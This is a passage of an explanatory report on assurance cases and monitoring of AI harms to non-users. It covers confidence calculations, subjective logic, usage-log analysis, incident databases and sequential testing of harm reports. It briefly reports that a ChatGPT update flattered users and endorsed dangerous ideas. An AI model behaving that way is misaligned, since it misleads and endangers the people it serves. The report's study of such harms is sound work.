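If trust fell by 8 points in states without a disclaimer rule and by 5 points in states that introduced one, the estimated effect of the rule is 3 points. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national scandal. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Researchers can partly check this by looking at earlier years, which sometimes show that the groups were already diverging. Suppose young workers in exposed occupations had been falling behind by 2% a year before generative AI. Over the three and a half years to June 2026, that trend would account for about 7 points of a 19-point gap.

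Better data would remove some of the remaining doubt. A payroll record contains a person's age, job and pay, but may not show what they studied or whether their employer bought an AI product. If a statistical office linked payroll, education and business survey records, researchers could compare similar graduates at firms that did and did not adopt AI, and track what happened to those who were never hired. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps the American data that already exist. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* warns that standard sources can struggle to capture jobs that new technologies create. That gap would bias against the developer in an assurance case, because the records would include the lost jobs but miss some of the new ones.

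## Stating confidence and uncertainty

A developer may calculate that its translation tool has taken less than 3% of translators' paid work, but the industry survey behind that figure could be wrong. The assurance case therefore has to state both how much harm the claim allows and how sure its author is that the claim is true. Readers easily confuse the two because both can be percentages and companies often give only one.

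### Risk and confidence

Suppose the company with the delivery robots claims with 90% confidence that they cause at most one pedestrian injury per million hours. The injury rate is the risk, and the 90% is the company's degree of belief that the true rate is no higher than claimed, which leaves a 10% chance that it is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecast. A forecaster whose predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20 can predict sun with 95% confidence, where the 95% describes how reliable her forecasting is.

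The same evidence supports many pairs of injury rate and confidence level. If the robots have run for 2.3 million hours without injuring anyone, the calculation behind the rule of three gives 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 per million hours, 95% confidence that it is at most 1.3, and 99% confidence that it is at most 2. A company that publishes the rate without the confidence level can choose whichever rate sounds best.

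The remaining 10% also matters more than it seems to. Bloomfield (2024) gives a formula for the expected probability of failure when a claim may be false, and it works for injury rates too:

expected rate = claimed rate × confidence + worst-case rate × (1 − confidence)

Suppose a company is 90% confident that its robot causes one injury per million hours, but the true rate could be as high as 50 if the company is wrong. Using that worst case, the expected rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 injuries per million hours. Halving the claimed rate while confidence stays at 90% lowers the expected rate only to 5.45, whereas raising confidence to 99% without changing the claimed rate lowers it to about 1.5. Most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the case is wrong, so pedestrians may benefit more from a more thorough investigation than from improvements to the robot. However, the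 formula requires a worst-case rate, which may be unknown for a new product.

### Chance, ignorance and missing claims

Some uncertainty comes from chance. Even if the true rate is exactly one injury per million hours, there is a 37% chance of no injuries in the next million hours and an 8% chance of three or more. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes it as uncertainty in the world, and distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the world. For example, the company may not know the true rate, or whether its records are any good. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) states that when a claim contains a number, confidence reflects epistemic uncertainty about that number.

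The argument may also leave out a hazard. The robot case lists collisions, trips and blocked pavements, but a robot could also startle a guide dog. Another million hours of records would narrow the estimate of the collision rate but would not add the missing hazard to the list. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites a study in which a hazard analysis with a wider boundary found previously unrecognised hazards in two AI systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognises faces for the criminal justice system.

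The 90% confidence derived from 2.3 million hours without a reported injury accounts only for chance. It depends on the assumptions that the company heard about every injury, that next year's streets will resemble last year's, and that "injury" includes every harm that matters. Someone who doubts any of these should have less than 90% confidence in the claim, and no statistical formula can determine how much less. Barrett and colleagues suggest a separate category, contextual doubt, for conditions outside the developer's control. For claims about wages or public trust, this may be the largest category of doubt.

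### A separate argument about confidence

Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 writing two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. The confidence argument explains why a reviewer should believe the safety argument, and attaches to it at marked places called assurance claim points. An author can put these points on evidence, on context, or on the step from narrower claims to a broader one.

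In the robot case, the safety argument would be that the robots stop before they touch a pedestrian, with the 5,000 trials as evidence. The confidence argument would cover how the company chose the dummies, who checked the logs, and why a test site resembles a pavement, so a reviewer concerned about toddlers would know to look there.

This separation is especially useful for non-users because it is easy to miss the step from "the company recorded no injuries" to "the robots injured nobody." With a claim point on that step, the author has to explain why the company would have heard about any injuries. The method does not produce an overall figure, so the reader still has to judge how much the gaps matter.

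### Assurance 2.0

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter standard for their method, Assurance 2.0. They ask for an "indefeasible" case, meaning that its authors have considered the credible objections so thoroughly that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

The method first requires each step to be deductive, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be true as well. This usually takes an extra condition, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim. If a company argues that its robots are safe because it has controlled three dangers, the side-claim is that there are no others. The side-claim needs its own support, such as evidence that the company diligently carried out a well-accepted hazard analysis.

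The author then weighs the evidence and has to judge whether what was measured is useful. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that returned from combat. It found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engines instead, because the count included only planes that had survived, and those with heavy engine damage had not come back. A complaints log can mislead in the same way, since it leaves out anyone who could not complain.

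One measure of weight, due to the codebreaker I. J. Good, is the logarithm of this ratio:

probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Suppose the claim is that the robots rarely hurt anyone, and the evidence is a year without complaints. If the claim is true, the chance of a year without complaints is 95%. If it is false and every injured person can easily complain, the chance is only 5%. The evidence is therefore 19 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises a reviewer's confidence from 50% to 95%. But if injured people do not know who runs the robots, the chance of a year without complaints might be 80% even when the claim is false. The evidence is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true, and the reviewer's confidence rises from 50% to 54%.

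Bloomfield and Rushby also favour evidence that would be surprising, given what the reviewer already knows, if the claim were false. After one year without complaints, a second is unsurprising and adds little. A hospital survey that found no injuries would add more, because it could have found injuries to people who never complained.

The next step is to search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team search first, then colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally outsiders. They mention an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch.

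Some assurance case authors count the defeaters they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes this count as a "Baconian probability", written 8|10 when the author has resolved eight of ten defeaters. It is not an ordinary probability, because the two unresolved defeaters may be trivial or fatal. It also covers only the defeaters the author has identified, so a company could score 10|10 without ever speaking to a pedestrian.

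Some doubts remain however hard people work to resolve them. Assurance 2.0 allows an author to accept a doubt if the risk is small enough, given both the chance that the author has misjudged the doubt and the worst that could follow. Minor doubts can add up, so ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not.

This is hard to apply to unfamiliar harms, as Barrett and colleagues found with cyberattacks. A developer might rely on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, but have some doubt about the monitoring. To accept that doubt, it would have to assess the risk from attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to recover. Resilience may help a company whose servers go down, but it is less useful to someone who has already lost a career.

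### How small doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for one small part of the cyberattack template, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven components. Three were pieces of evidence that the developer would detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five days and shut the model down within one day. Each of these had a side-claim, and a final side-claim stated that there would be no delays between the steps.

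Assurance 2.0 includes two methods for combining the confidence in each component into an overall confidence. The product method multiplies the confidences, assuming the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (1 minus each confidence) and subtracts the total from 1. In one example, with invented confidences of between 60% and 90% in the components, the product method gave an overall confidence of 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts method gave a confidence of zero.

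They then asked how confident the developer would have to be in each component, *p*, to reach 95% overall:

product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.3%

sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.3%

Few people could honestly claim 99.3% confidence that a company will shut down a profitable product within a day, and a complete case has far more than seven components. The second method, summing the doubts, gives a lower limit on confidence in the case however the components depend on each other, which is why it is so cautious. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this in their 2025 report, but Barrett and colleagues mistakenly describe both methods as assuming independence.

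Now suppose that one of seven independent components is "the company would observe harm to non-users", and that its author has only 80% confidence in it. The other six stay at 99.3%:

product: 0.80 × 0.993⁶ ≈ 77%

sum of doubts: 1 − (0.20 + 6 × 0.007) ≈ 76%

Even if the company became certain of the other six components, its overall confidence would rise only to 80%. It would do better to spend its money on finding injured pedestrians than on another thousand braking trials.

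The arithmetic also creates a bad incentive. If the author deletes the component about observing harm, the calculated confidence rises to 96%, the product of the other six. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this problem in 2024: removing part of an argument always raises the calculated confidence. They recommend checking the logic before calculating anything. A reviewer should then reject this case, because without the deleted component a lack of recorded injuries no longer implies a lack of injuries, but that depends on the reviewer noticing the gap.

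### Choosing how to combine claims

By August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending either method for general use. Both methods almost entirely ignore whether an argument needs all its claims to be true or offers them as different reasons to believe the same thing. Their newer method uses a different calculation for each situation. The table shows the results of these calculations for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

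| How the claims relate | Calculation | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of the confidences, each given the earlier claims | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Weighted average | 87% |
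| They support the same conclusion but overlap completely | The highest confidence | 90% |
| They support the same conclusion independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The calculation that gives 76% also uses confidences of 89% in the second claim and 95% in the third, each assuming that the earlier claims are true. The choice of calculation can matter more than the evidence, so an author who reports a total has to justify the calculation used. For Barrett and colleagues' example, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that each claim builds on the one before, which makes it correct after all to multiply the confidences.

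The last two rows are useful for harm that is hard to observe. Suppose a complaints line gives the company 80% confidence that it would learn of injuries, and a hospital survey gives 75%. If the two fail independently, the combined doubt is 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, and confidence rises to 95%. But people who are afraid of the authorities may avoid both the complaints line and the hospital. If the survey reaches only people who would have complained, confidence stays at 80%. The company should report a range of 80% to 95% unless it can show that the survey reaches people who would not have complained.

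The weighted average works well for conditions that occur one at a time, such as dry, wet and icy pavements, but using it for groups of people would bring back the averaging that PRAISE tries to prevent. Suppose the company is 95% confident that it treats customers acceptably and 20% confident that it treats pedestrians acceptably, and gives customers 90% of the weight. The average is 87.5%. But the claim that the company treats both groups acceptably is true only if it treats pedestrians acceptably, so confidence in that claim cannot exceed 20%.

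### Bayesian networks

When claims depend on each other in more complicated ways, an author can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each circle stands for something uncertain and each arrow for a dependence. Each circle has a table giving the probability of each outcome for every combination of its causes, and software updates the probabilities when new evidence arrives.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the method with software tests. A test's result depends on the software and on the test oracle, the procedure that decides what counts as a pass. With their invented probabilities, faulty software passes 33% of the time, largely because the oracle is unreliable. If the developer first checks that the specification is clear enough to test against, the rate falls to 13%.

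For harm to non-users, the injury reporting system serves as the oracle. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks the robots are equally likely to cause little harm or a lot, and is 80% confident that the reporting system works. In this simplified example, little harm produces no reports. A lot of harm produces at least one report 95% of the time if the system works, and none if it does not.

After a year without reports, the reviewer's confidence that harm is low rises from 50% to 81%. Confidence that the reporting system works falls from 80% to 68%, because a broken system would also produce no reports. If the reviewer had started with only 20% confidence in the reporting system, the same year without reports would have raised confidence in low harm to just 55%.

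An absence of complaints can even be a bad sign. Suppose the robots normally draw about ten complaints a year about blocked doorways, and one year there are none. The most likely explanation may be that the complaints line has stopped working, in which case the company should be less certain that nobody was hurt.

### Keeping ignorance separate from disbelief

A single probability can hide the difference between mixed evidence and no evidence. Someone might have 50% confidence in a claim because a hundred studies are evenly split, or because nobody has done any. Subjective logic keeps the two apart by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are:

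belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. The hundred evenly split studies give 0.49 for belief, 0.49 for disbelief and 0.02 for uncertainty.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply these formulas to software that detects traffic cones. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.96, a disbelief of 0.04 and almost no uncertainty. They then update this opinion while the software runs in a simulator. Confidence rises gradually while a safety threshold is met and drops at once when it is violated.

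That rule is sensible in a simulator, where the researchers know the position of every cone and can count every miss. Using it for harm that the people affected cannot report would be dangerous, because each week without a report would make the company more confident. After 98 such weeks, the formulas would give a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02.

The company can correct for this with trust discounting, which multiplies belief and disbelief by the trust placed in the source and adds the remainder to uncertainty. If the company has 80% trust that injured people would reach it, belief is 0.78 and uncertainty is 0.22. If a street survey then finds that hardly anyone knows who owns the robots, and trust falls to 10%, belief falls to 0.10 and uncertainty rises to 0.90. Disbelief stays at zero because there is no evidence that anyone was hurt.

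The top-level claim in the case also has to reflect this uncertainty. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) assign an opinion to every claim, assumption and item of evidence in a diagram, and treat each arrow as a rule for passing opinions upwards. Each rule has some uncertainty of its own, because an inference can be weak even when its evidence is good.

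This was tried on a small invented argument with three items of evidence. When the evidence was completely uncertain, so was the main claim. With complete belief in all three items, belief in the main claim was 0.86 and uncertainty 0.14. With mixed evidence, belief was 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21.

Belief in the example reached 0.86 even though one branch had no evidence. The argument treated that branch as extra support for a claim that another branch already supported, so the missing evidence did not lower belief in the claim. If both branches had been necessary, most of that belief would have become uncertainty. An author could therefore make a weak section on non-users look harmless by labelling it as extra support. A reviewer should check whether the claim would still follow if that section were false.

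Herd and colleagues acknowledge that several of their rules assume independent evidence, an assumption that often fails when measurements come from the same dataset or model. Their example shows that the calculation can carry ignorance from lower-level claims to higher-level ones. But they chose the starting opinions themselves, so it does not show that two reviewers would start from similar opinions.

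### Whether the numbers mean anything

Graydon and Holloway published the best-known criticism of such calculations in 2017. They examined 12 proposed methods and changed the inventors' own examples. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, every method could produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway also found that the inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases. They concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for decisions about critical systems.

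Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of them had negative views of numerical methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a body of evidence to one trustworthy number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could supply useful estimates.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the older methods used probability for too much, both to check whether an argument made sense and to decide how strongly to believe it, whereas Assurance 2.0 checks the logic separately and first. In 2025 they argued that their new method also avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They also make a broader case for numbers, citing the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that contributed to the failure. However,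 the managers who approved the last launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* relied on risk figures that were far too optimistic, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

This answers the complaint about implausible results better than the complaint about validation. A weather forecaster can state 95% confidence because someone has counted how often she was wrong, but nobody has collected a few hundred assurance cases with 95% confidence and checked whether about 5% of them failed. This would be especially hard for diffuse harms, since people may never find out which claims were false. Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew two methods within about a year of publishing them in 2024, which is to their credit but gives little reason to trust very precise confidence figures.

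Barrett and colleagues tried to make the starting estimates more consistent by using language models as a panel of experts. Others can repeat that procedure, which helps a reviewer. But the panel can give the same wrong answer every time, particularly if the models were trained on similar text.

The numbers are most useful for comparison. In the example with seven components, the important result is that one component accounts for most of the doubt, because the company then knows what to investigate. Whether the total is 77% or 70% hardly matters. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend much the same approach and say that the absolute values mean little.

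### How much work it takes

Graydon and Holloway also found no evidence that numerical methods stay practical in large cases. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) made a first estimate of how these methods scale. They modelled an argument as a regular branching tree, set its size from six published cases, and counted the decisions each method requires. They assumed that software would supply default settings for four steps out of five.

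For a case with about 350 claims and items of evidence, a Bayesian network took an estimated 14 hours and a method based on Dempster-Shafer theory took 26. Like subjective logic, Dempster-Shafer theory can leave some belief uncommitted. The paper's own method, Certus, lets users describe belief in words from "reject" to "certain" and took an estimated 13 hours. Without default settings, Certus was by far the slowest, at 270 hours compared with 18 for the Bayesian network.

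Diemert and Weber calculated these hours from times they chose by intuition, not from measurements. They allowed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. The case has 132 items of evidence, so about 11 of the 13 hours for Certus come from the five-minute guess. The Dempster-Shafer method looks slow mainly because it requires two ratings of each item, each counted as five minutes.

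Five minutes may be enough to confirm that a manager signed a document, but deciding whether a company would have heard about injured pedestrians might take a month and a survey. The estimate does suggest that the calculation itself is practical. For societal claims, gathering the inputs will take the most time.

### Wording a claim about society

Decision-makers will often read only the main claim and perhaps a summary, so doubts that engineers put in an appendix may not reach the city council. When the decision depends on a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby advise authors to state it in the claim and argue for it explicitly.

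A robot company might write, "Our robots do not discourage older people from going out (confidence 70%)." Readers can't tell from this how many people are discouraged, how strongly, or what the other 30% consists of. A better version would be: "Over the next year, our 100 robots will cause no more than 5% of residents over 70 to stop walking to the town centre. There is roughly a 30% chance this is wrong, mainly because we surveyed few people who had already stopped. We have not assessed the combined effect of our robots and other companies' robots."

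The council could act on the second version by paying for interviews at people's homes before it decides, or by allowing only 20 robots at first. It could also ask the other companies for their figures.

A confidence statement is better if it gives the chance of being wrong instead of the chance of being right. Barrett and colleagues recommend this because people take more risks when they hear the favourable figure. For example, patients are more likely to accept a drug if they are told it has "a 90% chance of no side effects" than if they are told it has a 10% chance of them. Barrett and colleagues also suggest a chart that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the level of expert agreement and the numerical confidence. In their example, the numerical confidence is low, and they expect a decision-maker to ask why.

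Sometimes the author has no defensible number. If the 30% came from a ten-minute conversation between two engineers, the author should say so or leave it out. The author should also avoid writing "we found no evidence of harm" when nobody has looked, since many readers will take it to mean there was no harm. The author could instead write "Nobody has measured whether older residents go out less", which a councillor can understand without knowing subjective logic.

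## Monitoring harm after deployment

Much of the evidence about harm to non-users can only appear after release. Someone has to set out to collect it, because the data that are easiest to get are mostly about customers. For example, before launch a robot company can truthfully tell the council that nobody has measured whether older residents go out less. If that is still true a year later, the council could fairly ask why.

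### Three kinds of data

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides monitoring data by source. Integration data cover which companies build products on a model and which industries use those products. Application data come from people's use of a finished product. Impact and incident data concern what happens to people and society.

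Suppose recruitment firms use a product built on a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, and the product marks down anyone with a gap in employment. The company that hosts the model, the product's developer and a rejected applicant each have too little information to notice the harm. The host can see that requests from recruitment firms have doubled, the developer can see the rankings, and an applicant who spent three years looking after her father sees only a rejection email.

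| Kind of data | Who collects it | Delay | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Companies that host models, and statistical offices that survey businesses | Days for a host's own counts, months for a survey | What each product does to people, and models that people run on their own computers | Low for individuals, though companies may treat the figures as trade secrets |
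| Application | Developers of the products | Hours or days | Anything that happens after the output leaves the product | High, because conversations contain private facts about users and people they know |
| Impacts and incidents | Regulators, hospitals, researchers, journalists | Minutes for a crash, years for a stalled career | Harm that nobody recognises or reports, and often which system was involved | High if someone has to match named records, low for totals |

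Stein and colleagues want governments to link these data. For example, if hosts reported how much each region used their models, researchers could compare those figures with regional employment. This would supply some of the data the labour market studies lacked, although it would not by itself show that AI caused any difference. Companies have little reason to share such figures voluntarily, because competitors could use them to find gaps in the market.

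### What usage logs show

Developers have far more data on how their systems are used than anyone else, and some now analyse it without letting staff read individual conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the company's tool for this, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The tool groups similar answers, Claude describes each group, and the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see only the descriptions and counts.

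In spring 2026, three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a Stanford lab found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Users therefore often bring Claude work that matters to non-users. But the log doesn't record what happens after the conversation. If a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter, the log may record a legal task and a satisfied user, but not whether the eviction was lawful or the tenant lost her home.

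*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which analyses 249,834 Claude conversations, illustrates the same limit. It classifies them by features of the conversation, such as how critical the task was, how users engaged with the output and how polite they were. The pilot also excluded Anthropic's business customers and anyone who builds products on Claude through its programming interface, so the software that ranked the carer's application would not have appeared in the data.

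Low misuse rates need the same care. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations contained requests that broke its election rules. That is about five conversations in a sample of 250,000, but the rate does not measure how many voters those conversations affected.

Protecting users' privacy can also hide harm to others. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only figures that combine more than 200 users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from tools like Anthropic's, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, a form of abuse that appeared in 40 of 250,000 conversations would be left out of the results. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 16,000 cases daily.

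The minimums protect users' privacy. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified nobody, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic responded by planning substantially larger minimums, which will protect users better but make rare harms harder to find. A developer can compensate by searching separately for each serious harm it already knows about, but it cannot do this for harms it has not thought of.

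Usage analysis can overstate harm too. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions and recommends allowing "nothing notable" as an answer. These mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. Anthropic discarded all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading groupings.

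Developers can supplement their logs with surveys, but these usually go to users as well. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June Economic Index report that it had previously been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions. The report linked the usage data of about 9,700 people to their survey answers about work. Roughly 30% of them had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. In December, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users, but not that of their partners or colleagues.

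Users sometimes report harm from someone else's decision to use AI. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a technical support specialist described being laid off because the employer wanted to replace the job with an AI system. Anthropic heard about this only because the specialist also used Claude and accepted an invitation to an interview, so someone who lost the same job but had no Claude account could not have reported it through these interviews.

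### Letting outsiders see the data

Anthropic's pilot gave outsiders considerable freedom. The company could check their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block a finding because it was embarrassing. However, it chose outsiders it already knew, ran every analysis itself and decided which results to share. It withheld or edited about 2–3% of the groups of conversations, mainly those that described how users had got round its safeguards. This is reasonable for security, but an independent evaluator needs those results to judge whether the safeguards work.

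The researchers also had trouble checking their questions. They tested them on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. It contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that worked well there gave misleading results in the real study. Anthropic found the work slow and has not yet decided how far it can expand the process.

For monitoring many harms, a social network's data would be more useful than a developer's. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* points out that most people encounter AI content on social media and messaging platforms. The developer of a video generator may know that a user made a fake video of a candidate, but only the network knows how many people watched it. If the network shares viewing figures, researchers can count the people exposed, but they would need a separate study to find out whether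 the video changed anyone's mind.

Outsiders can sometimes collect the data themselves. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla ran RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The project found that the recommendation algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the findings led to any changes. Projects like this also tend to run out of money, and UberCheats, an extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists.

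### Reports from the people affected

Automated monitoring needs help from people even when the victims are paying customers. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and that finding these depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

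In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a way to turn such reports into evidence about a particular system. They know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A town with delivery robots could set one up as follows.

The proposal allows users, their friends and relatives, and affected non-users to report harm. In the town, that would include anyone on the pavement. Each robot could carry a telephone number and a large identification code, so that a passer-by could report it without an app or the company's name. A report has to concern a specific system, because a general complaint about robots would not identify the fleet to investigate.

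The organiser then groups the reports by place, type of problem and type of person. One report of a robot blocking a dropped kerb may reflect bad luck, but thirty reports from wheelchair users about the same three corners suggest a fault in how the robots choose where to wait. If people can describe the problem in their own words, the organiser may also discover hazards the form doesn't list, such as robots startling guide dogs.

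Next, the organiser tests whether the reports exceed a preset level. This might be twice the number of reports expected from wheelchair users given their share of pedestrians. Setting the level in advance stops the company from explaining away a high number.

Finally, someone has to respond to the reports. The scheme should state beforehand what will happen when they cross the level, such as an inspection within a week and a ban on waiting at those corners until it is finished. Without this step, the scheme only collects complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, passes complaints to the bank, which has to reply to each customer. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from such patterns.

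The choice of organiser affects all these steps. The robot company knows when its software changed and can fix a fault at once, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. The council has less information and cannot change the software, though it can restrict the company's permit. For non-users the council is probably the better choice, because the company has little commercial reason to please people who do not pay it. The council should be able to demand route records and the dates of software changes from the company when it investigates.

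Informal reporting works only for some harms. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after about a week because users had posted many examples on social media of it flattering them and endorsing dangerous ideas. The examples were funny or alarming, and anyone could produce one. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that appeared to involve ChatGPT, but no comparable public response followed. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest this was because the problem was harder to fix and appeared on Reddit as a series of individual stories. A scheme that also took reports from relatives could have counted these cases.

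### Incident databases and vaccine reports

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI, but they define incidents differently and may all miss gradual harm. The AI Incident Database includes events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to actual harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes potential harm but defines an incident as "sudden" and public. A delivery robot's near miss with a toddler may therefore count in one database and not in another. If the robots gradually deter older residents from going to the shops, the change is neither sudden nor public, and it may not count in any of them.

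Incidents are difficult to count even when databases define them the same way. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads over many people. The sexualised images that users made with Grok could count as one incident or several million. The databases rely heavily on news stories, and the AI Incident Database encourages contributors with a leaderboard. If its yearly total doubled, the cause could be more harm, more use of AI, more journalists or a more active contributor.

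Drug regulators have more experience with this problem. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), for example, takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Each report names a vaccine, and separate records show roughly how many people of each age and sex have received it, so analysts can compare the number of reports with the number of people exposed. When one side effect turns up unusually often, officials investigate whether the vaccine caused it, because the reports alone don't prove that it did.

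An AI reporting scheme could copy most of this. Doctors could report injuries that involve robots, so the record would not depend on patients knowing whom to call. Companies could report how many hours their robots operate in each district. But a vaccinated person knows she had a vaccine, whereas a rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her. Reporting cannot work for the applicant unless the employer discloses that it used software, and preferably which software.

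Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. Near misses are more common than injuries, so a record of them grows faster. A town might have only two robot injuries in a year but 200 occasions when a pedestrian had to jump aside. Those 200 records would be enough to show that one corner was much more dangerous than the others. Compulsory crash reports leave out near misses.

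### Testing a record that keeps growing

Reports arrive continuously, and an organiser will want to check them often, but repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk only if the analyst runs it once. If the analyst repeats the test as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong rises to about 19% after ten checks and 32% after 50, and approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

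The analyst could reduce the false alarms by demanding much stronger evidence at each check, but would then miss real problems or notice them late. Waiting for a single test at the end of the year also avoids false alarms, but the system can keep hurting people until then.

Sequential tests avoid this choice by keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a set level, however often anyone checks the data. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these tests to reports of harm. One works like a series of bets against the claim that a group is not over-represented in the reports.

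Suppose wheelchair users make up 5% of pedestrians, and the organiser wants an alarm if they make up more than twice that share of the reports. The organiser starts with an imaginary £1. In a simple version of the test, each new report changes the stake as follows:

report from a wheelchair user: stake × 1.9

report from anyone else: stake × 0.9

If exactly 10% of reports come from wheelchair users, the stake does not grow on average, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches £20 is then at most 5%, so the organiser can check the stake after every report and raise the alarm if it reaches £20. If 8 of the first 25 reports come from wheelchair users, the stake reaches about £28 and the organiser raises the alarm.

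The organiser may want to watch ten groups at once. Dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm among them raises the alarm level for each group from £20 to £200. If wheelchair users file 30% of reports, the alarm typically takes about 45 reports instead of 25. This delay is modest, and the organiser can also notice a problem among blind people or parents with prams.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a total false alarm risk of 10%. Depending on the test and the level chosen, the tests raised an alarm for men aged 18–29 after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April 2021. Researchers confirmed only later, from the accumulated data, that young men were most at risk. But Dai, Gradu and colleagues already knew that myocarditis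 was the side effect to look for, whereas a town would have to search through many kinds of complaint at once.

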